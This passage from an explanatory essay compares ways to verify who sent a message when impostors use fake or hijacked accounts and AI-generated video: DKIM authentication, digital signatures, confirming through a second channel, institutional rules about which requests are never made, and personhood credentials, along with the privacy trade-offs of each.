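Authentication also fails when the attacker has access to a real account. *FBI raises alarm over deceptive phishing campaign targeting prominent people* (Kapko, 2026) describes a campaign that tricks victims into granting attackers long-term access to their accounts. An email sent from such an account would pass every check. Authentication adds little privacy risk, since mail providers already handle the messages, but a DKIM signature can later help a stranger prove that a leaked email is genuine.

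**Signed messages** carry a digital signature that ties them to the sender's private key instead of a domain and shows that nobody has altered them. Unlike a watermark, the signature meets the recipient's need because it remains valid whether the sender, an aide or a chatbot chose the words. It even protects against someone who has broken into the mail server but doesn't have the key.

The recipient still has to know whose key it is. Messaging apps can warn users when a contact's key changes, but the fake officials approach people as new contacts, so there is no earlier key to compare with the new one. Few people sign their email, so a missing signature rarely looks suspicious. A signature also makes it harder to deny having written something, which could endanger a source who writes to a journalist. Signal avoids this by letting the people in a conversation authenticate each other's messages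 without giving them proof that would convince an outsider.

**Confirming a message through a second channel** is the most useful check for most people. The FBI advises finding the person's phone number independently and calling it, and agreeing on a secret word with family. An impostor would then have to control the real person's phone as well as the account or address that sent the message. Calling a number given in the suspicious message doesn't confirm who sent it, and neither does a video call the sender arranges, because scammers use AI to appear as officials on screen.

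This check sacrifices little privacy but takes time, which is why many impostors press their targets to hurry. It is also less effective against invented people. An editor could have called Ervin B. Hoskins on the number he supplied and talked to someone using that name without learning that Hoskins was invented. To expose him, the editor would have needed an independent source, such as a former employer.

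Institutions can help people recognize some impostors by stating which requests they never make. The US Justice Department states that staff of its Criminal Division never use text messages or apps such as WhatsApp to ask the public for money. Anyone who knows this can dismiss such a message without judging how it reads. The rule doesn't help if the impostor asks for something else.

**Personhood credentials** would show that a real person controls an account without revealing who that person is. In the system described in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), an issuer, such as a government, checks that applicants are real people and gives each at most one credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without showing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so websites can't combine their records to track someone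 across sites.

Such credentials would make it harder to run thousands of fake accounts on one platform, but they wouldn't have exposed the seven journalists so easily. Each outlet would see a different pseudonym, so one operator could have posed as Hoskins at one newspaper and as someone else at another. The operators could also have borrowed or bought credentials from real people. And a credential that hides its holder's name can't show that an account belongs to Marco Rubio.

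To prove who wrote a message, a credential would have to include a verified name. This would help officials, banks and journalists who already work in public, but a platform that required it of everyone would end anonymous speech there. Even anonymous credentials can reduce privacy, because the issuer may ask for identity documents or a biometric scan at enrolment. People without identity documents could lose access to websites that demand a credential, and an issuer could shut out anyone it refuses to recognise.
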